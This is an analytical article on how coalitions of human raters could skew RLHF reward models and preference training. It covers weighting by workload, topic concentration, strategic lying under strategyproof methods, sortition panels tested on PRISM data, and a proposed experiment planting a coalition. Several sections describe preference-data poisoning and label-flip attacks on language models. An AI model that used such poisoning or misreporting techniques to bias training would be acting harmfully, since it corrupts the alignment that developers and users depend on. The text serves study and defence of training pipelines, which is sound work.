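Suppose a panel of 100 compares pairs of outputs on the inheritance tax, one balanced and one arguing for the tax. Ten members belong to a coalition that always chooses the output arguing for the tax. Among the other 90 members, 54 prefer the balanced output and 36 prefer the one arguing for the tax. If every member makes 50 comparisons, the balanced outputs receive 54% of the choices, and a Bradley–Terry reward model scores them 0.16 higher than the outputs arguing for the tax.

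Suppose the vendor pays per comparison and lets people work as long as they like. Each coalition member does 400 comparisons, while everyone else still does 50. The coalition supplies 4,000 of the 8,500 comparisons, or 47%. Panel members choose balance in only 32% of all comparisons, and the reward model scores advocacy about 0.76 higher than balance.

Work can be even more uneven in practice. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of Anthropic's data, an average of 4% each, when the company reviewed its workers on Mechanical Turk. Anthropic gave every comparison equal weight, so raters who did more work had more influence. It also asked raters how strongly they preferred an output and left out comparisons with the weakest rating, so a rater who always claimed a stronger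 preference would have lost none.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, has a similar imbalance. Its volunteers rate short notes that other volunteers attach to posts. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, analysed 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people and found that 20% of raters gave about 80% of the ratings. The most active raters were also more politically polarised than the rest.

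X shows a note to the public only if raters who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Nudo and colleagues ran X's published code with different sets of raters and found that a note's visibility often depended on a few dozen highly active users. A rule that should make it hard for one side to dominate may still give the most active raters disproportionate influence.

A developer can give every rater the same total weight by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons that rater made. In the inheritance-tax example, each of a coalition member's 400 comparisons would count for 1/400, and balance would lead 54 to 46 again. A limit of 50 comparisons per person would have the same effect, and the developer wouldn't pay for the other 3,500 comparisons.

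Ghafouri and colleagues tried this kind of weighting when they averaged the inconsistencies in PRISM, and each category's result changed by less than one point. Weighting matters less when people do similar amounts of work. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the median PRISM participant made 19 comparisons, close to the mean of 18.

Giving every rater equal weight has a drawback if some raters are better than others. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability and argues that treating them all the same is suboptimal. In one dataset with a small group of raters, reliability scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. In another, most of the extremely low scores belonged to people who had labelled too few samples for a stable estimate.

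Like the screening tests, such weights suit questions with a right answer better than contested political ones, where they could favour a disciplined coalition.

### When a coalition chooses its topic

A coalition can dominate one subject even when every rater does the same amount of work. Suppose 1,000 raters each do 100 comparisons. Twenty of them form a coalition and do all their comparisons on the inheritance tax, while each of the others does only one on it. The coalition supplies 2% of the dataset but 2,000 of the 2,980 comparisons on the tax, or 67%. Giving each rater the same total weight doesn't change that share, because everyone has already done 100 comparisons.

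Some topics receive very few ratings even in large datasets. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) analyses votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. In one release of the data, topics had between 589 and 37,478 votes, excluding ties. A group that added 600 votes would supply about half the votes on the smallest topic but less than 2% on the largest.

People also specialise without any plan to influence a model. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) found that some active Chatbot Arena users asked about many subjects, while one concentrated on history, government and civilisation. On Community Notes, raters returned to posts by the same authors more often than expected by chance, and the most active raters did so most.

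The simplest remedy is to assign comparisons at random. The coalition of 20 would then receive about 20 of every 1,000 comparisons on the tax. The developer would have to limit how many tasks a rater can decline; otherwise, coalition members could skip other tasks until they got one about the tax.

Random assignment is harder when raters write their own prompts. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset and in PRISM, the person who wrote a prompt was the only one who judged the answers. Community Alignment, which *Cultivating Pluralism* introduces, also includes prompts that raters wrote, but at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

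A developer could let raters write prompts and send each prompt to several other raters chosen at random. A coalition could still fill the data with questions about the tax, but it couldn't choose who judged the answers. The drawback is that the person who asked for help may be the best judge of whether an answer helped.

If raters must be free to choose what they compare, the developer could give each rater equal weight within every topic. About 620 of the 980 other raters would do at least one comparison on the tax, so the coalition's share of the weight on that topic would fall from 67% to about 3%. But this works only for topics the developer has thought to separate.

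### How one strategic rater can mislead training

Neither remedy stops raters from lying about what they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a rater can gain by lying. It calls a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other raters do.

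Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an output by d qualities, such as accuracy or brevity, each measured by a number. A rater's value for the output is a weighted sum of these numbers, and different raters have different weights. The developer wants the model with the highest average value across all k raters. The paper assumes that these raters represent the population, which is what recruitment and the lottery are supposed to achieve.

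In their simplest example, one rater, Ana, cares only about brevity, and the other, Ben, cares only about politeness. Output A scores 0.5 on both qualities. Output B scores 0.75 on brevity and zero on politeness. Ana can get output B by pretending to dislike politeness as much as she likes brevity.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| True value to Ana | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| True value to Ben | 0.5 | 0 |
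| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value that Ana claims | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after Ana's lie | 0.5 | 0.75 |

This lie works against Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximises total value to raters using cautious estimates of what they want. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to help the worst-off rater.

A single liar can do much more damage by exaggerating about something irrelevant. Suppose 100 honest raters care only about accuracy, each with a weight of 1. One more rater cares only about whether the output praises a certain company. Output A scores 0.9999 on accuracy and zero on everything else. Output B scores zero on accuracy, 0.01 on praise, and 0.99995 on its number of bullet points, which nobody cares about.

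If everyone is honest, output A has a total value of 99.99 and output B has 0.01. But if the liar claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 100, output B appears to have a value of 99.995, so the method chooses it. The true total falls by 99.98, and the liar gains only 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a lie like this can destroy almost all the value a model could have provided.

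This is a worst case, because the liar claims a preference 100 times as strong as anyone else's and the proof assumes an unlimited number of comparisons from each rater. Real raters can show how strong a preference is only through their choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater chooses the preferred output 73% of the time when the gap in value is 1, and 99.3% of the time when it is 5. To exaggerate, the liar would choose the output with more bullet points every time, even if it had only one more.

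A developer could cap claimed weights. With a cap of 2, the lie about bullet points would add only 2 to output B's total. But Ana's lie would still work, because her claimed preferences are no stronger than her real one.

No method can remove the incentive to lie in every case without a large sacrifice. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which states that if at least three options can win and the rule involves no chance, the only strategyproof voting rule is to let one fixed person decide. Treating each option as an output turns any election into a training problem, so a strategyproof training method faces the same limit.

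Suppose one of 100 raters decides everything. That rater gives output A a value of 1 and output B slightly less, while the other 99 give A a value close to 0 and B a value of 1. The method chooses A, with a total value of about 1, although B would provide nearly 100. With k raters, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this result to methods that use chance.

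### Using the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that a model can raise or lower each quality independently. A model could then be as brief as Ana wants and as polite as Ben wants, so neither would have a reason to lie. Under this assumption, the developer only has to decide whether the raters want more or less of each quality. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that person's own comparisons, with a margin of error.
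2. Take the median weight for each quality.
3. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

Exaggerating a preference has little effect on a median. If the median weight on politeness is positive, the model will be polite, and someone who wants politeness gains nothing by claiming a larger weight. If the median is negative, that person's positive weight is already above the median, so raising it further doesn't move the median.

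In the bullet-point example, 100 raters put zero weight on bullet points and one claims a weight of 100. The average is about 1, but the median is zero. The median weight on accuracy is 1, so the method would choose output A. The formal guarantee doesn't cover this example, because a choice between two outputs doesn't let the developer set each quality independently.

The guarantee is that a rater's gain from lying is at most of order

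κ × √(d/m)

where m is the number of comparisons each rater makes and κ is larger when the comparisons tell the developer little about some of the ways the model could behave. Four times as many comparisons would halve the bound. A small incentive to lie remains because an estimation error can give a weight the wrong sign.

The method also has a cost, even when everyone is honest. Its shortfall from the best average value is at most of order

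√(d/k) + k × √(d/m)

with the second term also multiplied by a measure of how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour. The first term comes from using the median instead of the average. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of raters. A developer that recruits ten times as many raters would need 100 times as many comparisons from each of them to keep it constant. With the 3,603 raters of Community Alignment and its median of 67 comparisons, k × √(d/m) would be about 440 even for one quality, so the bound would probably rule out nothing.

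A median also ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 60 raters have a weight of −1 on some quality and 40 have a weight of 5. The average is 1.4, so more of the quality would increase total value, but the median is −1. Adding raters in the same proportions wouldn't close this gap. The first term in the formula is therefore reliable only when opinions are spread fairly evenly around the average.

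The theorem covers one liar at a time, and a coalition can gain by trading votes. Suppose the model can score anything from −1 to 1 on brevity and on politeness. These are the true weights of three raters and the value each receives:

| Rater | Weight on brevity | Weight on politeness | Value if all are honest | Value after Ana and Ben trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Ben | −1 | 5 | −4 | 4 |
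| Cleo | −1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |

If everyone is honest, both medians are −1, so the model scores −1 on both qualities. In the trade, Ana and Ben each claim a weight of 5 on both qualities, which raises both medians to 5. If only Ana lied, her value would fall to −6. The method protects Cleo from either of them acting alone, but not from both acting together.

### When training works like a vote

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about ordinary training, which pools everybody's comparisons. They prove that, on average over all questions, the trained model gives each person the same value as a lottery that picks one of the recorded choices at random for each question and follows it.

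If raters always choose the output they prefer, their choices show only a direction on each question, not how strongly they feel. Training then works like a separate vote on each issue. The weighted result for an issue is

the sum over all raters of (share of the comparisons on that issue) × (+1 for output A or −1 for output B)

A result of 0.2 means the lottery picks output A 60% of the time. A rater who votes for the output they like less can only end up worse off, so the vote is strategyproof.

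The weights in this formula are shares of the comparisons, which unequal work and topic concentration distort. The coalition that supplies 67% of the comparisons on the inheritance tax has 67% of the vote on it. None of its members would gain by lying, but the coalition would still decide the result.

When raters sometimes choose the output they like less, how often they do so reveals how strongly they feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that raters then always benefit from exaggerating, but the effect is limited. Suppose 100 raters have equal weight, and one of them would honestly choose output A 73% of the time. Choosing A every time raises its chance in the lottery by 0.27 percentage points. Even switching from always choosing B to always choosing A would change that chance by only one percentage point.

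The two papers make different assumptions about how training combines preferences:

| | Kleine Buening and colleagues | Wojtowicz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What training combines | A separate estimate of each rater's weights | One pool of choices |
| Most that exaggeration can add | As much as the largest weight a rater can claim | One full vote on each comparison |
| Which output wins | The one with the highest estimated value | Each output, in proportion to its votes |

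The dishonest rater who cared about bullet points succeeded because a claimed weight of 100 could outweigh 100 honest people and a tiny lead was enough to decide the whole result. In the pooled lottery, the same rater would have one vote in 101.

Real training may fall between the two. A developer that trains a model to produce high-scoring outputs doesn't usually want it to give the less popular answer 40% of the time. The more strongly training favors the higher-scoring answer, the more a small coalition gains by turning a narrow minority into a narrow majority.

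The voting result also requires that people's values be weighted sums of a fixed set of qualities, and that the questions in training have the same mix as the questions users later ask. The developer must fix the raters' weights beforehand, so raters must not be able to gain weight by working longer or choosing their topics. The developer can meet this last condition by weighting raters equally and assigning them questions at random.

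Raters would also have to be decisive for their votes to show only the direction of their preferences, and many aren't. Those who repeated only 68% of their choices in the earlier test were far from decisive. If ten of 100 equally weighted raters chose advocacy every time instead of 80% of the time, they would raise advocacy's share of the vote by two percentage points.

Voting on each issue can also be unfair to people with strong preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that when raters have the same weight on every question, the result can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total value if a small group cares intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposes. The loss was limited in four real datasets, including choices by 2,387 raters from Community Alignment. But in Community Alignment, some people were worse off than they would be with a model that answered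 at random.

Coalitions can trade votes here too. Ana would lose a little by voting for politeness, and Ben would gain much more. If he voted for brevity in return, both would benefit. But with equal weights, a coalition of ten on a panel of 100 could control no more than 10% of the vote on any issue.

### How little corrupted data can change a model

Experiments suggest that corrupting a small share of preference data can change a model's behaviour. *SAFER* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which corrupting 0.5% of the data, or flipping 0.3% of the labels, was enough. On a panel of 1,000 raters who do equal work, five people produce 0.5% of the data. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) found that, across a wide range of models, the effect grew log-linearly with the corrupted share, so a small increase could have a disproportionately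 large effect.

Other results are less alarming. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs favoured answers with a particular slant. After training, two models preferred the slanted answer in about 99% of those pairs, but the effect on prompts outside the training data was limited. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also cites a 2025 theoretical analysis that found misleading a model may take many corrupted comparisons.

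Part of the difference is probably that some attackers choose which comparisons to corrupt. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the most influential votes on Chatbot Arena and found that removing 0.003% of all votes, or three in every 100,000, could change which model ranked first. Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which classic reward models also use. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert raters and carefully constructed prompts, were much more robust.

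A change at the top of a close ranking is much smaller than a change in a trained model's behaviour. Finding the most influential votes to remove also requires seeing the whole dataset, which raters normally can't do. The figures of 0.3% and 0.5% therefore don't show that three to five raters could capture a panel of 1,000 if the developer assigned their tasks at random. The danger would be greater if raters chose their own tasks. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, 0.5% is 500, half the number the whole panel would normally complete on the inheritance tax.

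Developers can also change the training method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes a form of DPO that either removes the K most influential preference pairs or gives influential pairs less weight. This could help against a few influential false labels, but the developer has to choose K. Because the method works on pairs rather than raters, a coalition could avoid detection by spreading its influence over thousands of ordinary-looking choices. A sincere minority might also lose some of the comparisons that matter most to it.

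### From the pool to the model

The selection theorems of Flanigan, Baharav, de Azevedo and their colleagues cover only the lottery that fills the panel. Kleine Buening and colleagues start with a representative panel, and Wojtowicz and colleagues start with raters whose weights are already fixed. None of these papers proves a bound that covers both the lottery and the training.

In the simplest case, all k raters have equal weight and get random tasks, and training works like the pooled lottery. A coalition's average share of the vote is then its expected number of seats divided by k. Under MaxEntropy, when the pool is rich enough, lying raises each member's chance of selection by at most order k/n. A coalition of c people therefore gains at most order ck/n expected seats, or order c/n of the vote. This bound is the coalition's share of the pool multiplied by a constant, but the constant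 proven for MaxEntropy can be enormous.

If training strongly favours the majority's choice, the developer needs to bound both the coalition's average number of seats and the chance that it wins many more than expected. The same is true for the median method. A coalition with less than half the seats can't push the median outside the range of the honest raters' weights, but it can still change the median's sign if honest raters are closely divided.

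Both calculations take the pool as given. A movement that floods the pool with sincere supporters would keep its extra influence under equal weighting. A training method designed to detect lies wouldn't reduce that influence either, because the supporters would be reporting their real preferences.

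## An assembly lottery applied to real rater data

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) ran an assembly lottery on real raters. They treated the people who had rated chatbots for PRISM as a pool, drew a panel that matched the US population on paper, and compared a model trained on the panel's ratings with one trained on everybody's. They call their method Democratic Preference Optimization, or DemPO. They tested whether a representative panel produces a better model, and they didn't plant a coalition. But they describe the pool and the lottery in enough detail to check the theorems on manipulation against a real set of raters.

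### The pool and the panel

PRISM's participants were paid workers on Prolific. Kirk and colleagues ran 33 studies, nearly all of them for a single country, and allotted places so that each region of the world had similar numbers of participants. They filled 386 places from about 36,200 eligible workers in the US, and 77 places from 389 in New Zealand. If eligible workers within each country had equal chances, a New Zealander was about 19 times as likely as an American to get a place. A coalition with members in several countries would have done best to sign up those in countries with few eligible workers.

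Sana and colleagues could use ratings from 1,394 of PRISM's 1,500 participants. They set quotas on seven features: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. The targets came from US population figures, with a tolerance of 10%, so a group that makes up 20% of US adults had to hold between 18% and 22% of the seats. People who answered "Other" or "Prefer not to say" had no quota. The largest panel that could meet all the quotas had 145 members, and they used Leximin to draw a panel of that size.

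Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in PRISM's US study group. Another 27 were in the UK group, and most of the rest were in other countries. Sana and colleagues accepted this compromise because it gave them more raters to choose from. The panel therefore had roughly the American mix of ages, religions and degrees, but most of its members lived outside the US, which none of the seven quotas could correct for.

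The lottery also came after the ratings, whereas an assembly draws its members before they start work. Because the ratings already exist, paying a panel member after the draw can't change them. But a dishonest developer could look at the ratings first and keep redrawing until it got a panel it liked. Using random numbers from a source outside the developer's control would prevent this.

### Hard Panel and Soft Panel

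DemPO has two versions. *Hard Panel* trains the model only on the ratings of the people drawn. *Soft Panel* skips the draw and uses everyone's ratings, weighting each rater by their selection probability. Someone with a 40% chance of a seat counts four times as much as someone with a 10% chance.

Both versions use DPO, which adjusts the model to reduce a quantity called the loss. The loss on a comparison is high when the model favours the output that the rater rejected. Let Lᵢ be rater i's average loss over all their comparisons. Averaging within each rater first means that someone who made 80 comparisons counts no more than someone who made 20. For a panel S with k members, Hard Panel minimises

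(1/k) × the sum of Lᵢ over everyone in S

If πᵢ is rater i's selection probability, Soft Panel minimises

(the sum of πᵢ × Lᵢ over everyone in the pool) / (the sum of πᵢ over everyone in the pool)

These two quantities are equal on average over the lottery. In the first formula, rater i contributes Lᵢ/k if drawn, which happens with probability πᵢ, and nothing otherwise, so the average contribution is πᵢ × Lᵢ/k. Rater i contributes the same amount in the second formula, because its denominator is the sum of the selection probabilities, which is k when every panel has k members.

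For example, suppose a lottery for two seats always picks Ana and then picks either Ben or Cleo with equal probability. Their losses are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. The Hard Panel loss is 0.4 if Ben is drawn and 0.6 if Cleo is, for an average of 0.5. The Soft Panel loss is (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0)/2, which is also 0.5.

The proof compares losses for one fixed model, but training on Ben's panel and on Cleo's panel would produce two different models, and neither has to resemble the Soft Panel model. A coalition might dominate a Hard Panel by chance, while its weight under Soft Panel is the same every time.

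### How the trained models compared

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They compared the models using a 75-clause "constitution" for AI from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed rules and voted on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all. It then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in a new random order each time.

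The table gives the results for the 8B models. A model scored 4 points when GPT-5.2 ranked it first and 0 when ranked last. US-Rep was trained on a subset of PRISM that Kirk and colleagues matched to the US census. The fourth column is an estimate based on the number of training steps.

| Model | Raters | Comparisons | Passes through the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | about 20 | 2.46 |
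| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 | about 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| Starting model | – | – | – | 1.49 |

Hard Panel beat the full pool in 61.8% of direct comparisons and US-Rep in 57.6%. Soft Panel beat the full pool in 52.0%. The order was the same for the smaller models, and the gap between Soft Panel and the full pool doubled from 0.038 points at 1B to 0.076 at 8B.

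Sana and colleagues conclude that representative panels bring a model closer to the public's values, but the Soft Panel result supports this only weakly. GPT-5.2 preferred the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time, a bigger edge than Soft Panel's 52.0%. Compared with the full pool, Soft Panel also both gave scarce groups more weight and stopped people who made many comparisons from counting more than others. The second change could have produced some or all of the gain without any quotas.

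Hard Panel's lead is larger but harder to explain by representation. If representation were the main cause, Soft Panel should have gained about as much, since the two objectives agree on average. Instead, the less data a model was trained on, the higher it ranked. All the models were trained for the same number of steps, so Hard Panel went through its comparisons about 20 times while the full pool went through them twice. Sana and colleagues noticed that this repetition changed the models with less data more, and retrained those models for fewer steps so that the total change matched across models. The order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly, but the retrained Hard Panel still saw each comparison about 12 times.

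A better control would train models on data from 145 raters drawn without quotas. If those models did as well as Hard Panel, the quotas couldn't be the reason for its lead. The researchers also drew only one panel, so their margin of error for the 61.8% figure (60.2% to 63.4%) reflects variation in the judge's rankings but not variation between panels.

DemPO therefore shows that a developer can run an assembly lottery on rater data, and that the choice of raters can change how a model behaves. It provides no evidence about whether a coalition could exploit the lottery.

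### Whether the theorems cover this pool

The manipulation theorems all require large groups of people who match on every feature. For the DemPO pool, the thresholds are nearly the same.

With 145 seats, Goldilocks requires at least 146 people in every feature-vector group. The p-norm rules require only enough large groups to meet the targets, but each of those groups must exceed k/n of the pool, here 145/1,394 or 10.4%, so it must also have at least 146 people. MaxEntropy has a similar condition. A pool of 1,394 can contain at most nine groups of that size, while seven features with only two values each would allow 128 combinations.

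Some demographic categories in PRISM are too small for any of the three guarantees to apply. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study of the same participants, PRISM's 1,500 people included 122 Black people, 121 Hispanic people, 106 people aged 65 or over and 95 Asian people. Each category has fewer than 146 members, even before the other six features divide it further. Filling the quotas requires people from every category, so at least one group would always be too small. The guarantees could apply only if Sana and colleagues had merged these categories with larger ones.

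Real groups are probably far smaller. In Flanigan and colleagues' largest assembly pool, 1,727 volunteers had 762 different feature vectors on seven features, an average of 2.3 people per vector. When Kirk and colleagues tried to rebalance PRISM's census-matched samples, they found no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to add. Someone who falsely claimed a missing profile like that would not have to share its seats with any honest rater.

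Recruiting more people could satisfy the p-norm condition, but if the smallest group that the rule relied on made up 1% of the pool, a panel of 145 would need more than 14,500 raters. Even then the bound would be too loose to use. The ∞-norm bound on one liar's gain would fall below 100% only at about 29,000 raters, and would reach 11% at 145,000.

Using fewer quotas doesn't help much either. If the only quota were on a yes-or-no feature that divided both the population and the 1,394 raters exactly in half, the condition would hold and the ∞-norm bound would be 47%. But nobody could gain by lying, because joining the other half would make it slightly more crowded.

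The theorems don't establish how much a coalition could gain from the DemPO lottery. An attack can fail even when the guarantee against it is loose or missing. In Baharav and Flanigan's tests, Goldilocks resisted a lone liar better than Maximin did, even though none of the pools met the condition for its guarantee.

### What Leximin's weakness means here

Sana and colleagues chose Leximin partly because it protects people in scarce groups from very low chances of selection. But it can also guarantee a seat to someone who lies. One seat carries 1/145 of the training weight, or 0.69%. That is nearly ten times an equal share of the pool, but small enough that a lone liar would have little effect on most questions.

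A coalition is more worrying, because in Flanigan and colleagues' worst case for Leximin, 72 liars could take 72 of the 145 seats, one short of a majority. Their proof uses pools at least as large as the square of the number of seats, which here would be 21,025 people.

The problem persists in a pool the size of PRISM. Suppose the 1,394 raters are 73 city graduates, 73 country non-graduates and 1,248 city non-graduates, and the panel must be half urban and half graduate on average. As in the earlier pool of 1,000, the city non-graduates have no chance of a seat if everyone is honest. If 72 of them claim to be country graduates, Leximin gives each liar a 95% chance. Together they would get about 68 seats on average, or 47% of the panel, although they make up 5% of the pool.

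PRISM's raters are spread over many profiles, so it doesn't look like this. A cruder lie better shows what might happen in a less unusual pool. Suppose age were the only quota and people over 65 had to hold a fifth of the seats. At most 106 raters could fill those 29 seats, so each would have at least a 27% chance. If 72 younger raters claimed to be over 65, they would expect about 12 seats instead of six or seven. They would nearly double their influence but still hold only 8% of the panel.

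With seven quotas, a clever coalition might win many more than 12 seats. How close it could get to 68 depends on which profiles are missing from the pool and how the quotas link them.

### From selection probability to training weight

The theorems bound a person's chance of selection, while a developer cares about how much that person can affect training. Soft Panel connects the two directly, because rater i's share of the total weight is

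πᵢ/k

If lying can't raise anyone's selection probability by more than G, it can't raise their share of the weight by more than G/k. A coalition of c people can therefore gain at most c × G/k of the weight. When MaxEntropy's conditions hold, this bound is of order c/n, the same as for the pooled lottery in the last section. Hard Panel has the same bound on average, but the coalition's gain can exceed it in a lucky draw.

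Even when no theorem applies, a lottery limits how much weight a coalition can get, because no rater's selection probability can exceed 1. In the DemPO pool, this caps each rater at 1/145 of the weight. A coalition of 14, or 1% of the pool, can therefore have at most 9.7%, and a majority takes at least 73 people. The limit holds for any lottery rule and whatever lies the coalition tells, provided it doesn't control more accounts than the developer thinks it does.

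Soft Panel also avoids correlated selection because it uses only each rater's probability of selection. A coalition with an expected 30% of the 145 seats gets exactly 30% of the weight, whereas on a Hard Panel it might win 40% or more by luck.

Since nobody has to sit on the panel, a developer using Soft Panel could also choose a convenient panel size k. A notional panel of 20 would need matching groups of 21 people instead of 146, without discarding any ratings. But one person could then have up to 5% of the weight, and a small panel has less room to represent small groups unless the quotas only have to hold on average.

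The bound is exact for the Soft Panel formula but only approximate for the way Sana and colleagues trained their models. They trained on batches of about 33 comparisons and rescaled the weights in each batch to add up to the same total. If a batch contained a single comparison, rescaling would give it full weight no matter who made it, so people with more comparisons would again count for more. Larger batches reduce this effect but don't remove it. A developer could make the bound exact by picking raters at random in proportion to πᵢ, then picking one of each rater's comparisons at random.

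Weight is also only part of influence, since a coalition could still concentrate on one subject, exaggerate or trade votes.

### A test that plants a coalition

No published experiment seems to have planted a coalition in a pool of raters, drawn an assembly from that pool by lottery, and measured the coalition's effect on a trained model. Flanigan and colleagues and Baharav and Flanigan tested one liar at a time and studied only the draw. The DemPO experiment included model training but no liars. Combining the two approaches would take fairly little work, since PRISM's ratings are public and Sana and colleagues have released their code.

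The coalition needs a goal that researchers can measure, such as making the model take sides in political controversies. Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to have six conversations, two of them about something controversial. A separate AI model could label each reply in those two conversations as neutral or as taking a side. The researchers would then change the coalition's ratings so that its members always preferred a reply that took a side, and leave their other ratings unchanged.

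Coalitions of 14, 42, 72 and 139 people would make up about 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the pool. The third size matches the worst case for Leximin. Each coalition should enter in four ways, so that the test can separate the effect of lying from the effect of recruitment:

| Entry route | Who joins the coalition | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed voting | Raters already in the pool | Their true features |
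| Lying | Raters already in the pool | Scarce profiles |
| Flooding | New raters | True, ordinary features |
| Rented accounts | New raters | The account owners' scarce profiles |

For the two routes with new raters, the researchers could copy the conversations of randomly chosen participants and change the ratings.

The liars also need to choose their profiles carefully, because if all 72 claimed the same scarce profile, they would mostly compete with one another. A simple search could start there, change one member's profile at a time, and keep each change that raised the coalition's total selection probability. Each step requires another run of the lottery software. On the assembly pool of 1,727 people, Baharav and Flanigan needed about six minutes on a laptop for Leximin and 33 seconds for Maximin. A thousand steps would take about four days with Leximin and nine hours with Maximin, so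 it makes sense to search with Maximin and then check the best lies under Leximin.

The test should compare Leximin, Goldilocks and MaxEntropy with a plain lottery that has no quotas. It should repeat the search for each rule, because a lie that works against Leximin may fail against the others. MaxEntropy would be the hardest to run. De Azevedo and Gölz needed about six minutes on a machine with 64 GB of memory to draw a single panel from the same pool of 1,727. Drawing 1,000 panels at that speed would take more than four days. The researchers might have to use fewer features or a smaller panel, and do so for every rule to keep the comparison fair.

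They should measure the outcome at three points:

1. The coalition's total selection probability divided by k, which is its share of the weight under Soft Panel.
2. The number of seats it wins on each of 1,000 Hard Panels, including how often it wins 40% or a majority.
3. How often the trained model takes a side on controversial prompts that nobody used in training.

To give the third measure a scale, the researchers could first train several models in which the coalition has a known share of the weight, such as 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, and record how often each model takes a side. Suppose a coalition of 72 gets into the lottery by lying, and the resulting model takes sides as often as a model would if the coalition had 15% of the weight. The coalition would then have about three times the influence that its 5% share of the pool would suggest.

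Each condition would need more than one Hard Panel, because a coalition of 139 would win 14.5 seats on average in a plain lottery, but the number would often vary by three or four seats between draws. Training on 20 panels would reduce the uncertainty in the average to less than one seat. That would take a lot of compute with an 8B model, so the researchers could use the 1B model for most runs and repeat only the most alarming results with the larger one. The plain lottery would also be the control that the DemPO experiment lacked, showing how well a model does with 145 raters and no quotas.

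A developer could use the results to decide what to fix. If lying helped under Leximin but not under MaxEntropy or Goldilocks, changing the lottery would be enough. If it helped under every rule, the quotas would be the problem, and the developer would need more raters from scarce groups or quotas on fewer features. If flooding worked as well as lying, the developer should spend its money on recruitment instead.
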